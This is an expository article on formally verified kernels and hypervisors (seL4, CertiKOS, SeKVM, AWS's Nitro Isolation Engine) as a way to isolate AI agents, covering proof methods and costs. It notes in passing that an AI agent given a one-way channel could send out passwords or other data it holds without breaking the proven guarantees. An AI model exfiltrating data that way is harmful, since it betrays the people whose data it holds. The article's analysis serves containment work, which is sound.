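Suppose the only permitted flow of information between programs A and B is from A to B, written A ⇝ B. The programs are in separate domains and share a page of memory that A can write and B can only read. A can also notify B through an asynchronous endpoint, which doesn't make the sender wait for the receiver.

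First consider what A can learn. Imagine two runs in which B holds different cryptographic keys and everything else is the same. B has no permitted path to A, so the theorem implies that A sees the same thing in both runs, even if B's code does everything it can to reveal the key. This excludes, among other things:

- a system call that lets B write its key into A's memory;
- an error code that tells A whether B was waiting for a notification;
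- a scheduler that runs A earlier because B has gone to sleep;
- a processor register that still contains part of B's key when A starts to run.

The error code shows why some parts of the proof need manual work. To deliver a notification, the kernel has to check whether B is waiting, so its code may behave differently in the two runs. The proof must show that A can't see this difference. Most kernel functions don't read confidential data, and the team's tools could handle those largely automatically.

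The one-way rule also limits how A can send data. A can't use an ordinary synchronous endpoint, because the send would complete only when B was ready, which would leak information about B to A. A can't get an acknowledgement either, so if it overwrites the shared page before B has read it, the data is lost and A can't detect the loss.

Because A is allowed to send data to B, the theorem limits what B can learn only across runs that look the same to A. If A's secrets differ between runs, the theorem places no limit on the difference B may see. A can therefore send B any data it holds, including passwords, and an agent given such a channel can misuse it without violating the theorem. If a third program C may send to A but not to B, A can also forward C's data to B. But C's data can reach B only if A acts, so a designer can put a small verified program in A's place to decide what to forward.

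### The processor schedule

Under the theorem, scheduling can't depend on what any domain is doing. seL4 does this with a domain schedule, a list of domains with a duration for each. The kernel works through the list and then starts again. If a domain has nothing to do, the kernel can't give the rest of its time to another, because the other domain could then detect that the first was idle.

Until 2026, developers had to supply this schedule as a C file and compile it into the kernel. *Runtime Domain Schedules* (Klein, Kolanski and Zupancic, 2025) describes this as a stop-gap that had become inconvenient. Giving a verified kernel binary a new schedule invalidated the verification. A system also couldn't change its schedule while running, although an aircraft may need different schedules on the ground and in the air. Proofcraft gives the example of virtual machines, which may need long time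 slices while they start and shorter ones later to respond quickly.

Klein and his co-authors propose keeping the domain scheduler in the kernel but letting a program with a special "domain capability" fill in the scheduler's list at run time. The list can hold several schedules, separated by markers, and the program can switch from one to another in a single step. The researchers decided against removing the scheduler from the kernel and letting an ordinary program choose which domain runs, because that would invalidate the information-flow theorems and they saw no way to restate them.

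According to seL4's release notes (2026), version 15.0.0 introduced this interface on 31 March 2026. Existing users of domains had to replace their C file with code that sets the schedule at start-up. Proofcraft announced in June that it had implemented and verified the change.

The existing information-flow proof still applies if the domain capability no longer exists or no program uses it. In a system with a single schedule, the start-up program can set the schedule and then delete the capability. A system that changes schedules later has to leave the capability with some program. That program can affect when every domain runs and could use this to send information to all of them, so its code has to be trustworthy.

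Confidentiality also holds only between domains, not between arbitrary threads. The integrity theorem could still protect two AI agents in the same domain, but for the confidentiality theorem to cover them too, each needs its own domain and its own share of processor time. The new interface stores a domain's number in eight bits, which allows at most 256 domains. That is probably enough for a dedicated device but would be tight for a server with many agents.

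Proofcraft announced the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm in April 2025 and completed the confidentiality proof in August 2026. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026), Ryan Barry of Proofcraft explains that two kinds of object were new to the security proofs: virtual processors for guest operating systems, and the state of the floating-point unit. The kernel loads their contents into physical registers, where they may remain after it switches to another program, so the team had to develop new proof techniques.

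## Multicore kernels and cloud hypervisors

All of seL4's proofs are about a kernel running on one processor core. *seL4 Multikernel Roadmap and Concurrency Verification* (Lewis, 2024) calls seL4 the world's most highly assured kernel, but "only when running on a single core". Server processors have dozens or hundreds of cores, so this seriously restricts anyone who wants to run AI agents on a server. Other groups have verified kernels and hypervisors that use several cores, or have tried to make the proofs more automatic, but all of them had to simplify something.

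### Why more processors make a proof harder

When seL4 handles a system call on one core with interrupts switched off, nothing else runs until the call finishes. The kernel can therefore break an invariant partway through an operation and restore it by the end, so no program can observe the broken state.

With two cores, each core can act between any two steps of the other. If each takes n steps, there are (2n)!/(n!)² possible orders, which is 184,756 for ten steps each and about 138 billion for twenty. A proof can't check these orders one at a time, so it has to show that most of the differences between them don't matter.

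Programmers usually control this with locks. A lock lets only one core at a time use some shared data, so a proof can often treat everything a core does while holding the lock as a single step. But hardware ignores software locks. Li, Li and colleagues, in *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, give an example in which this matters. A hypervisor keeps a page table for each virtual machine, much as a kernel does for each program. Suppose the hypervisor wants to give virtual machine N the free page 7, while page 8 holds private data of virtual machine M. Compare two versions of the code:

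- The correct version takes the lock, writes "page 7" into N's table and releases the lock.
- The insecure version takes the lock, writes "page 8", overwrites it with "page 7" and releases the lock.

Both versions leave the table in the same final state. On a single core they would be equally safe, because N can't run while the hypervisor does. But if N has a second virtual processor running on another core, that core's hardware may read the table between the two writes, which lets N read M's data. Both versions can still be proved correct by refinement if the proof treats the locked code as one step.

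### CertiKOS and proof in layers

CertiKOS, a kernel developed at Yale and presented in 2016, showed that a kernel running on several cores at once could be proved functionally correct. Its developers used the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq. Li and colleagues put the kernel at 6,500 lines of code and the verification at three person-years.

The proof divides the kernel into layers. Write M@L ⊑ S for "module M, running on top of layer L, refines specification S". Let L0 describe the bare machine, and suppose that M1 implements locks, M2 manages memory and M3 manages page tables. One then proves:

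**M1@L0 ⊑ L1, M2@L1 ⊑ L2 and M3@L2 ⊑ L3.**

Refinement carries over from layer to layer, so the three modules running together on the bare machine refine L3. The proof about page tables can use the simple description of a lock from the layers below, so it doesn't need to cover how the lock works.

To handle the billions of possible event orders, which layers alone don't address, the method describes shared data through a log of all the events that the cores generate when they use the data. Replaying the log gives the data's current state. A proof about one core represents all the others by an "event oracle", which supplies whatever events they have added to the log since the core last checked. The proof assumes only that the others follow certain rules, such as not changing data that another core has locked. If their events can't interfere with the data in use, the proof can move those events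 to before the operation and treat the rest as an ordinary sequential program. The result holds for every order of events because the proof never assumes a particular one.

The CertiKOS developers wrote a new kernel for this purpose, with a simpler interface than seL4's. Their proof shows that two cores running the kernel's own code never conflict over the same data, but Li and colleagues point out that it doesn't model the hardware that reads a shared page table while the kernel is changing it. The two versions of the page-table code above would therefore satisfy the same specification.

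### Hyperkernel, Atmosphere and automatic proof

In 2017, a group at the University of Washington presented Hyperkernel, a research kernel designed to reduce the manual work in these proofs by having an SMT solver do them. These solvers handle formulas of a fixed size well but often fail on loops that can run any number of times, because a proof about such a loop usually needs an invariant that a person has to find.

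The developers therefore made the interface finite, so that every system call does a bounded amount of work. For example, when a Unix program duplicates a reference to an open file, the kernel has to search a table for the lowest free slot to hold the copy. In Hyperkernel, the program names the slot, and the kernel only checks that it is free. The solver could then check 50 system calls and other entry points against their specification. The drawback is that the interface differs from that of Unix, and programs or libraries have to do the searching. Hyperkernel also runs on only one core.

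Atmosphere is a microkernel written in Rust and verified with Verus. Developers write specifications and hints next to the Rust code, and Verus turns them into formulas for an SMT solver. Rust's compiler enforces rules about which part of a program owns each piece of memory, so the solver has to consider fewer cases in which two pointers refer to the same place. Developers have to write invariants that Hyperkernel's bounded interface makes unnecessary, but they can keep a more conventional kernel design.

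### SeKVM: a small core inside Linux

KVM is the hypervisor built into Linux. Together they have more than two million lines of code, which were not written with verification in mind. In 2021 Li and colleagues at Columbia University verified the security of a modified version, SeKVM, using proofs about only a small part of its code.

SeKVM splits KVM into two parts, KCore and KServ. KCore has 3,400 lines of C and 400 of assembly code, plus a cryptographic library that others had already verified. It runs at a higher privilege level than everything else and controls all access to the memory and registers of virtual machines. KServ contains the rest of KVM and the host's entire Linux kernel. It provides the complicated features, such as simulated devices, but can access a virtual machine's data only as KCore allows.

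The theorems hold even if an attacker completely controls KServ, all the other virtual machines and any devices that can access memory directly. Li and colleagues prove that a virtual machine's private data can't influence what the attacker sees, and that the attacker can't influence the virtual machine's work on that data. So a flaw in the two million lines of Linux no longer exposes the virtual machines, provided that KCore's proof and its assumptions hold.

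Two features of a real hypervisor required new proof techniques. One was that cores share page tables. In the team's version of refinement, a specification may not merge several updates into one step if other cores could see the updates separately. The proof therefore fails for the insecure code, which makes two visible changes to the table when its specification allows only one.

Virtual machines also reveal some data on purpose. Suppose a virtual machine encrypts a file and sends it over a network card that KServ operates. The data KServ receives depends on the file, so strict noninterference fails, even though the encryption keeps the contents secret. Li and colleagues replace the encrypted data in the specification with a number from a "data oracle", which may depend only on the state of the reader, here KServ. This masks the intended disclosure, so any remaining influence is a leak that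 the proof must rule out.

This approach relies on the virtual machine to encrypt properly. The authors assume that virtual machines don't reveal their own private data, deliberately or by accident. As with seL4's one-way channel, the theorem therefore doesn't stop an AI agent from sending out data it can already access.

The team found bugs in its first version of the split, most of them during the noninterference proofs. The code matched its specification, but the specification was insecure, as had happened with seL4's read-only capabilities.

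The verification took two person-years and used Rocq. SeKVM keeps most of KVM's functionality. It runs unmodified operating systems on several virtual processors each, supports existing Linux drivers for Arm hardware, and according to its developers is only modestly slower on real workloads. Most of its limits are in the theorem, which excludes side channels such as timing and covers confidentiality and integrity but not availability. A compromised KServ could presumably still stop a virtual machine from running.

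### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines, and unrelated customers often share a server. Since 2017 the Nitro Hypervisor has isolated their virtual machines from each other, but it also contains device drivers and business logic, and AWS didn't design it for verification. AWS has now put the isolation into a new, smaller program beneath the hypervisor, the Nitro Isolation Engine.

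AWS announced the engine in December 2025 and made it generally available on 10 June 2026, alongside its Arm-based Graviton5 processor. *AWS' powerful Graviton5 CPU makes its debut* (Wheatley, 2026) reported the launch. All virtual machines on Graviton5 servers use the engine, and customers don't have to switch it on. AWS calls it the critical component of the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud.

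Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains that the isolation engine's design follows Rushby's idea of a separation kernel. The Nitro Hypervisor still decides when to create a virtual machine, how much memory to give it, when it runs and whether to move it to another server, but it no longer has special privileges. To do anything that touches a guest (a customer's virtual machine), it has to send the engine a request, called a hypercall, which the engine checks before acting on it.

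*Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes the "stage two" translation table as the engine's main means of control. A guest's operating system manages what appears to be physical memory, and this table maps it to real memory. The page table in the KVM example has the same function. A hypervisor that can't change these tables directly can't give itself access to a guest's memory.

The Nitro Isolation Engine's models and proofs in Isabelle/HOL had about 260,000 lines in December 2025 and about 330,000 by mid-2026. An ordinary laptop could check the December version in half an hour. Specifications make up a large part of the total. Amazon's *Isabelle/HOL* lists descriptions of the processor architecture, the Rust code and its correct behaviour, and the security properties. The code itself is much smaller, though Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, only calls it "minimalist" and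 doesn't give a line count.

#### Functional correctness

The developers wrote the engine in a subset of Rust they call μRust, which leaves out features such as traits and dynamic dispatch. They defined the meaning of μRust programs inside Isabelle/HOL. Each function has a contract, which requires that if a precondition P holds when the function starts, the function finishes without an error and a postcondition Q holds afterwards. This rules out crashes, infinite loops and invalid memory accesses.

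To prove a contract, one works backwards from Q. The weakest precondition of code C for Q, written wp(C, Q), describes all the states from which C finishes without an error and makes Q true. It then remains to show:

**P implies wp(C, Q).**

Suppose C computes z = x + y with non-negative 64-bit integers, and Q requires z to be at least 10. Then wp(C, Q) is the condition 10 ≤ x + y < 2⁶⁴, because a sum of 2⁶⁴ or more would overflow. P implies this condition if it restricts x and y to values between 5 and 1,000. If P only requires both to be at least 5, the proof fails, which shows the developer that the code can overflow.

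The contracts use separation logic, in which an assertion can describe one part of memory without describing the rest. Once someone proves a function correct on its own part, the logic guarantees that all separate parts stay unchanged. This is useful because a specification usually has to cover what doesn't change. Amazon Science gives the example of a virtual processor that requests to be turned on. Since it must already be on to make the request, the engine returns the error "AlreadyOn" and changes nothing else. Even this trivial case has a long formal specification, partly because it must record every other check the request has already passed.

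#### Confidentiality and integrity

For the security theorems, the team wrote a more abstract specification in which each hypercall is a single step, and connected it to the contracts by refinement. The confidentiality theorem is a form of noninterference, like seL4's. If two states look the same to an observer before a step, they must still look the same after it. The engine would violate this condition if it gave a guest a page of memory that still held another customer's data. According to Amazon Science, the engine always erases a guest's memory before reusing it.

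As in SeKVM, this condition is too strict for a working system. For instance, a hypervisor that schedules virtual processors has to know whether a guest has turned one off. The theorem therefore holds only "up to" certain permitted disclosures from a guest. Each permitted disclosure weakens the theorem, and permitting all of them would make it empty. The theorem is stronger when the observer can see more, and Chong, Dockins and colleagues describe their definition of the observer as "expansive".

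The integrity theorem states that an operation on one virtual machine doesn't affect the private state of another. This is simpler than seL4's integrity theorem, which has to allow for any policy a system designer might write.

#### What the proof covers so far

Mulligan's announcement in December 2025 said that the engine behaves as specified "for all operations". The later account by Chong and colleagues is more modest, and probably the better guide. It lists these as verified:

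- the core hypercalls for managing virtual machines;
- guest power management and various utility hypercalls;
- part of the handling of aborts, which are the exceptions the processor raises when, for example, a guest uses an address that has no memory behind it.

PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller are still to be verified. PCI is the standard way to connect network cards, storage and accelerators to a processor, and these devices can often read and write memory directly. A mistake in the code that assigns a device to a guest could therefore undermine the isolation that the verified code provides. The virtual interrupt controller delivers interrupts to guests, so errors there may be less likely to expose memory, but it is also part of the engine that guests depend on.

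Graviton5 has 192 cores, but the abstract specification treats each hypercall as a single step. The KVM example shows that this can hide a leak if another core can see a page table halfway through a change. Mulligan says the team separately proved the engine's locks and other coordination mechanisms correct, using Verus and a framework called Iris. *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus* (Parno, 2026) also reports that Verus was used on key components of the engine. Correct locks are necessary, but they wouldn't rule out the insecure page-table code. Amazon Science leaves the reasoning about concurrent code to a future post, so it is unclear from its account whether the proof rules out such leaks.

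Almost everything public about the verification comes from AWS itself. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) lists a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group as independent validation, but that review was done before AWS announced the engine. AWS has published its general proof tools as open source, and Saidi says it plans to let third parties inspect the engine's source code and proofs. Outsiders could then check the list of permitted disclosures and the proofs' assumptions, which include that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Until then, customers have to trust AWS's description of what it proved. That still seems better than trusting an unverified hypervisor, because a company is much less likely to be wrong about having a machine-checked proof than about having found all its bugs by testing.

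### One seL4 per core

seL4 already has a version in which all cores share one kernel, a design called symmetric multiprocessing (SMP), but nobody has verified it. Trustworthy Systems' *Multicore seL4 Verification* describes an earlier project to develop the necessary methods. Mcleod, in *Multiprocessing on seL4 with verified kernels*, considers a verified SMP version "still a long way away".

The planned route is a multikernel, in which each core runs its own copy of the single-core kernel. Von Tessin's *Towards High-Assurance Multiprocessor Virtualisation* describes such a design for seL4. The design divides memory and devices between the copies, so all cores can run kernel code at once without sharing kernel data. The opposite approach shares everything but puts one lock around the whole kernel, which makes cores wait for each other.

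The multikernel is attractive because each copy of the kernel is still a sequential program, and the existing proofs are about a sequential program. But before those proofs apply, someone has to show that the copies have separate memory and that nothing on one core can interfere with a kernel running on another. For example, if two programs on different cores share a page of memory and one of them uses it for a message to its kernel, the other could change the message while the kernel is reading it, which can't happen on a single core.

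Von Tessin also developed a framework in Isabelle/HOL for extending proofs about a single-core kernel to a multikernel, and applied it to seL4. The framework accounts for possible delays before one core's writes to memory reach the others. It covers the "total store order" model, which Intel and AMD processors follow. Arm and RISC-V processors, on which seL4 has its security proofs, generally allow more reordering of memory operations, so combining those proofs with the framework would take more work.

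Proofcraft lists a verified multikernel as one of its five main areas of work, but the verification was still in progress in 2026. One open problem is starting the system. seL4's start-up code itself selects which memory to use, but in a multikernel each copy of the kernel must receive a different part. In an abstract for the 2026 seL4 Summit, Daniel Schwyn of the company Neutrality proposes moving these decisions into a separate program that runs before the kernel and gives each copy a list of its resources. This would also separate verified from unverified code more clearly.

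A multikernel would be fairly rigid for its users. Ordinary programs can run threads that share memory on several cores, but Mcleod lists support for such programs as future work. He suggests that the restrictions may matter less for systems with a fixed set of components, such as those in many vehicles and devices. They would matter more on a cloud server, where virtual machines start and stop and many need several cores. He plans to move from the multikernel to SMP gradually, first developing methods for concurrent proofs on the multikernel, then introducing a common domain scheduler, a common kernel address space, faster notifications between cores and other kinds of sharing.

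In a prototype from Riverside Research, only one core runs the seL4 kernel, and the other cores forward their system calls to it. This keeps the kernel sequential without copying it, but that one core has to handle system calls for the whole machine. The prototype runs on x86 processors, and its developers describe their idea for verifying it as preliminary.

### Taking the core out of a large system

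Nobody has verified a large existing hypervisor line by line. SeKVM and the Nitro Isolation Engine each started with a system that was too big to verify. Both designs move the code that enforces isolation into a small core and remove the privileges of the remaining code. SeKVM's core, KCore, is about 0.2% of the size of KVM and Linux combined.

This works because checking a decision is usually much simpler than making it. To place a new virtual machine well, a cloud provider's software has to weigh how busy the server is, what the customer has paid for and perhaps what other servers could do. The core only has to check that the memory given to the machine doesn't belong to someone else, which is enough to keep the machine isolated. Hyperkernel divides the work this way on a smaller scale when a program picks a slot and the kernel checks that it is free. seL4 also does so when it leaves the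 division of memory to a user program.

Verifying only a small core doesn't help where a property depends on how well the code outside the core makes decisions. The core can stop a scheduler from reading a guest's data, but it can't easily ensure that the scheduler is fair. It can stop a file server from reading the wrong program's memory, but not from returning the wrong file. For these properties, someone has to verify the larger program or accept the risk that it fails.

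## How proof effort grows with size and change

The second premise in the case for verified kernels is that proof effort stays manageable as the proved part of a system grows and changes. seL4 has the longest public record of this effort. According to Heiser's 2026 article, the first functional correctness proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, not counting frameworks that other projects can reuse. The seL4 proofs have since grown to well over a million lines, although the kernel still has only 10,000 to 12,000.

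### What the first proof cost

Published totals for the original project range from 11 to 25 person-years because they count different work. A lecture by Heiser (2023), *Formal Verification and seL4*, gives this breakdown:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing the kernel and its Haskell prototype | 2 |
| Writing, testing and debugging the C code | about 0.3 |
| Proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
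| Proof that the C code refines the executable specification | 3 |
| Proof about the fast path | about 0.4 |
| Reusable frameworks | 9 |
| Total given in the lecture | 24 |

The items add up to slightly less than 23 person-years, so the total probably includes some work missing from the breakdown. The two refinement proofs took 11 person-years, mostly for the step between the specifications, where the team also had to prove the invariants. Adding the frameworks gives the 20 person-years that many papers quote. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives about 25 for design, documentation, implementation and verification together. The team thought it could repeat all of this in less than 10 person-years, presumably because it already had the tools and libraries.

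The line counts differ for similar reasons. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C, but 1,200 of them were start-up code that the proof didn't cover. In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, Heiser says that people wrote only 165,000 lines of the proof and tools generated the rest. Trustworthy Systems describes all 200,000 lines as manually written. Heiser's figure is probably more accurate, since his lecture gives 167,000 lines for the two refinement proofs.

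The later proofs took less effort. According to the lecture, the confidentiality proof took 3.4 person-years and the proof linking C to machine code took 2, most of it spent building tools.

### Cost per line

Heiser estimates that designing, implementing and verifying seL4 cost $400 per line of code. He compares this with $1,000 per line for software certified at level EAL6+ of the Common Criteria, an international standard for security evaluation with seven levels. He attributes the $1,000 rule of thumb to Green Hills, which sells the INTEGRITY kernel and had it certified at that level in 2008. Both numbers are rough estimates from the products' own developers.

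The figure of $400 per line also seems to leave out the cost of the frameworks. Heiser's 2019 slides give $350 per line for 12 person-years of proof, which implies about $250,000 per person-year. At that rate, $400 per line covers about 14 person-years, which is roughly the effort spent on the design, the code and the non-reusable proofs. Charging all 24 person-years to seL4, including the work on the frameworks, would raise the cost to about $700 per line.

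That is still less than $1,000. The proof also gives stronger evidence about the code, because even the highest Common Criteria level requires only an informal argument that the implementation is correct. However, the $1,000 includes an independent evaluation, and Heiser doesn't mention one in his estimate for seL4.

Most software isn't built to that standard, so the comparison with ordinary engineering matters more. Heiser thinks a conventional kernel of this size would take four to six person-years. In 2017 Klein and colleagues similarly put the cost of verification at about five times that of good-quality embedded software. In a 2026 article, Heiser says that only a highly reusable product can justify the effort. A kernel is a favourable case because many systems can share its cost, whereas a company would have to pay the full cost of a program that only it uses, for one purpose.

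### Proof size and specification size

Heiser considers the size of the specification a better guide to proof effort than the number of lines of proof per line of code, a ratio papers often use to compare verification projects. He calls that ratio meaningless because the length of a proof depends on what it proves. In his sorting example, each added condition makes the proof longer while the code stays the same.

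In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) measured how proof size depends on the statement being proved. They examined 15,018 lemmas (intermediate theorems) with about 215,000 lines of proof from six Isabelle projects. Four were parts of the seL4 verification: the invariants, the refinement proof between the two specifications, authority confinement and confidentiality. The other two, JinjaThreads and SATSolverVerification, came from a public archive of Isabelle proofs.

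For each lemma, the researchers counted the distinct definitions in its statement and the total number of lines needed to prove it. If s is the first number, the second was roughly:

**proof size ≈ c · s²**

A statement with twice as many definitions tends to need about four times as much proof. This relation held within each project, but the amount of proof needed for a statement of a given size varied widely between projects.

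This might happen because every operation has to preserve every invariant. A kernel with 50 operations and 150 invariants would have 7,500 combinations, most of them easy because the operation doesn't touch the relevant data. If the kernel doubled in size, to 100 operations and 300 invariants, it would have 30,000 combinations, four times as many.

People often state a lemma in more detail than its proof requires, and in most of the projects this made the correlation much weaker. The researchers corrected the measurement by ignoring definitions that never appear in the proof, which they could do only because the proofs already existed. Klein and colleagues argue that an experienced engineer could remove obviously irrelevant definitions beforehand, but this would be less exact.

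In a later study of the entire archive, the quadratic relation fitted well for only about 50 of some 200 entries. Most of the best-fitting entries were about software, so the relation may hold for much software verification but not for formal proofs in general.

Two further studies by the seL4 team found, respectively, that the specification and C code of each seL4 system call grow in proportion to each other, and that the effort for a proof grows in proportion to its length. Combined with the quadratic relation, these findings suggest that effort grows with the square of the specification's size. *Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) and Heiser's 2026 article both state this conclusion, but it goes beyond what the team measured. Klein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet shown that the size of a lemma's statement tracks the size of a system's specification, or built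 a model that predicts the cost of a new project.

Comparisons between systems give mixed support for the idea that proof size grows with the square of specification size. In Heiser's figures, seL4 has 4,900 lines of specification and SeKVM has 1,700, so seL4 should have about eight times as much proof, and it has about seven times as much. CertiKOS has 1,400 lines of specification, so seL4 should have about twelve times as much proof as CertiKOS, but it has less than twice as much.

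### Ten times the size

Suppose nevertheless that the quadratic law holds for whole systems, and that a system with a specification the size of seL4's takes 11 person-years to verify. A system with a specification n times as large would then take 11n² person-years, so one ten times as large would take 1,100. If its developers could instead divide it into ten independent modules, each the size of seL4, the modules would take 11 person-years each, or 110 in total.

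This calculation is an illustration, not a forecast. Matichuk and colleagues measured individual lemmas rather than whole systems, and they didn't measure code size. The calculation's constant also comes from a single project whose team was inventing its methods during the work.

The general argument for modules comes from Heiser. If verifying a specification of size n costs n², then splitting it into k equal parts costs:

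**k · (n/k)² = n²/k**

Heiser calls this highly optimistic for two reasons. First, the modules together will almost certainly need a larger specification than the undivided system, because each module's specification has to include assumptions about the other modules. If this made each of the ten specifications 20% larger, the total would rise from 110 to about 158 person-years. If it doubled them, the total would be 440. Second, the formula leaves out the effort of proving that the modules work together as intended.

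His second reservation is that a minimal microkernel has few separate parts. Anything that could easily stand alone already runs outside it, and what remains is closely connected. For example, deleting an object in seL4 involves capabilities, memory and threads. A large part of the proof effort therefore went into invariants about the whole kernel. Heiser says that every supposedly simpler or more modular equivalent of seL4 he has seen gives up some generality or performance.

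Modularity is more promising outside the kernel, where the kernel isolates the modules from each other. Heiser's 2019 slides include figures for BilbyFs, a file system written in Cogent, a language whose compiler generates part of the proof. The team verified two of its functions in 14 person-months, at $100 to $260 per line depending on the part. More than nine of those person-months went into code that both functions use, after which the simpler function needed only one more person-month. These figures suggest that dividing code sensibly into modules can make some proofs take little effort, although they cover less than half of a fairly small file system.

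### Changing a verified kernel

A proof about one version of the code may not apply to the next. Klein and Kolanski (2021), in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification*, list three sources of change: the code, the proofs themselves, and the proof assistant, whose new versions can break old proofs. The proof base that the team has to manage grew from 200,000 lines in 2009 to about 500,000 in 2015 and a million in 2021. Most of this growth seems to come from new security proofs and processor architectures, since the kernel's code grew much less.

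How much proof work a change requires depends mainly on which descriptions of the kernel it affects. If a programmer makes a C function faster without changing what it does, the proof that connects it to the executable specification may need repair, but the abstract specification stays the same, so the security proofs still apply. Removing seL4's faulty read-only rights changed the specification only slightly and took less than a person-week.

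A change to an invariant affects much more of the proof. In the kernel with 50 operations and 150 invariants, a new operation has to preserve all 150 invariants, and a new invariant has to be checked against all 50 operations. Changing an existing invariant can take more work than adding one, because all 50 operations have to preserve the new version and any proof that assumed the old version may also fail. Repairing such a proof may require another invariant, which again has to hold for all 50 operations.

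seL4's mixed-criticality version shows what this can mean in practice. It adds kernel objects that hold budgets of processor time, and it can charge a server's time to the program that called it. Message passing therefore now affects budgets and scheduling. Klein and Kolanski name the mixed-criticality features and multicore support as cases in which abstraction didn't protect the existing proofs. Proofcraft's *News* (2026) calls the mixed-criticality version the largest new seL4 feature, with wide-ranging changes to the kernel's code and interface.

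Heiser's slides from October 2019 list the mixed-criticality proofs for 32-bit Arm and RISC-V as due at the end of that year. Proofcraft announced functional correctness for RISC-V in June 2026, six and a half years after that date, and the 32-bit Arm proof still doesn't reach the C code. Gaps in funding may explain much of the delay, since the same slides mark several other proofs as unfunded, but the people who knew the proofs best still misjudged the date by years.

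Ports to new processors have been more predictable, at least for 64-bit Arm. In a 2023 lecture, Heiser said he expected its functional correctness proof in the first quarter of 2024, and Proofcraft announced it that April. A port leaves most of the kernel's logic unchanged, and the team has separated some of the architecture-specific proofs from the generic ones. For RISC-V, the team also used one general structure to describe the different levels of page tables, which made the proof much faster to complete. The security proofs for 64-bit Arm nevertheless took until August 2026.

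The team also checks proofs automatically whenever the code changes, and outside contributors can test whether a proposed change would break one. These checks catch problems early, but someone who understands the proof still has to repair it.

Klein and Kolanski conclude that maintaining such proofs is commercially viable, though still slow and not cheap. They spoke for Proofcraft, whose business depends on this being true, but the company has maintained the proofs for five years since. Few people can do this work, and a project that loses its specialists could end up with a proof that covers only an outdated version of its code.

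### PROVERS and the shortage of specialists

The US military's research agency, DARPA, is trying to reduce this dependence on specialists. DARPA (2023) announced the PROVERS programme (Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems), which ExecutiveGov reported would run for 42 months in three phases. The programme funds tools to guide software engineers towards designs that are easy to prove and to reduce the work of repairing proofs. According to DARPA's *Pipelined Reasoning of Verifiers Enabling Robust Systems*, the programme builds on an earlier project on using AI to write and maintain proofs.

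*Industrial Scale Proof Engineering for Critical Trustworthy Applications (INSPECTA)* (Cofer, 2024) presents a project led by the aerospace company Collins to integrate verification tools into ordinary development so that engineers can verify systems step by step. Carnegie Mellon University's *Enabling Developers to Write Provably Correct Software* describes a grant with a similar goal. Defense and Munitions' *BAE Systems to aid secure Department of Defense software development* reports a $6 million contract for BAE. Many changes to seL4 leave most of its proofs intact, so the article exaggerates, at least for seL4, when it says that proofs need rewriting every time the code or specification changes.

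These statements mostly describe what the groups hope to achieve. PROVERS also funds specialist work, including Proofcraft's port of the mixed-criticality proof to 64-bit Arm, so it hasn't removed the need for experts. The tools will probably help first with small components that have stable interfaces. A harder test would be to have an ordinary engineer change one of seL4's global invariants and repair everything that depends on it.

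### Kernels with tens of millions of lines

In 2011 Klein and colleagues wrote that nobody would be able to prove, or even properly assure, the security of mainstream operating systems within the next 20 years. Fifteen years later, the largest verified kernels still have only around 10,000 lines, so the prediction has held up so far.

One can get a rough sense of the labour by using code size as a stand-in for specification size. Linux had reached about 40 million lines by 2025, according to a report cited in Heiser's 2026 article. That is twice the figure Heiser gave in 2020 and about 4,700 times the size of the verified seL4:

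| Lines of code | Quadratic cost, person-years | Cost as independent modules of seL4's size, person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 8,500 | 11 | 11 |
| 85,000 | 1,100 | 110 |
| 40 million | about 240 million | about 52,000 |

Neither column is a serious estimate for Linux, but the gap between them matters because a government or a group of large companies could conceivably pay for 52,000 person-years (about $13 billion at Heiser's rate), while nobody could pay for 240 million. Linux is probably not near the lower figure, because its parts share memory in kernel mode. A proof about one part can assume that its data stays unchanged only if somebody also proves that the other parts don't change it.

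Verifying only the code that a particular machine uses would make the task much smaller. Drivers made up more than half of Linux in a study that Heiser's lecture reproduces, and a server needs only a few of them. But a kernel of 850,000 lines would still take 1,100 person-years to verify in the modular case and 110,000 in the quadratic case.

The developers would also have to specify the kernel. At seL4's ratio of specification to code, 40 million lines of C would need about 23 million lines of specification, and it is hard to see how anyone could check that these describe what users want. Proving higher-level properties such as integrity would help, but someone would still have to write the specification and prove that the code meets it while thousands of developers kept changing the code.

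These limits all come from the labour that proofs require. No theorem rules out a correctness proof for a program of 40 million lines. No algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it meets its specification, but that doesn't prevent people from proving a particular program correct, especially one they designed to be verified.

Other limits would remain even with unlimited labour. No one can prove that a kernel meets its specification while it contains bugs that violate it, so the developers of a kernel with tens of thousands of bugs would first have to remove every such bug, and perhaps redesign much of the kernel. A proof also cannot establish that the specification matches informal expectations, or that the hardware behaves as the model assumes.

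If proof effort grows with the square of specification size, cheaper proofs would only slowly increase the size of the system that developers can afford to verify. Heiser's comparison of systems suggests, very tentatively, that automatic tools reduce the effort by a factor of five where they work. The same budget would then cover a specification only about 2.2 times as large, since 2.2² is roughly five. To cover one ten times as large, proofs would have to become a hundred times cheaper, unless the developers could also divide the system into modules.

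## Proofs written by AI

Language models are the most plausible source of a hundredfold reduction in proof effort. In studies from 2025, they re-proved between about a third and a half of the theorems in existing verified software, mostly those with short proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) reported in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* that they had used AI agents to verify an entire small Unix-like kernel in 102 days. The researchers still had to decide what to prove and design much of the proof's structure.

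### Proposing, checking and repairing

To prove a theorem in a proof assistant, a person enters commands called tactics, each of which turns the current goal into simpler ones. The proof is complete when no goals remain. A language model can write the tactics instead and use the proof assistant's error messages to correct its mistakes.

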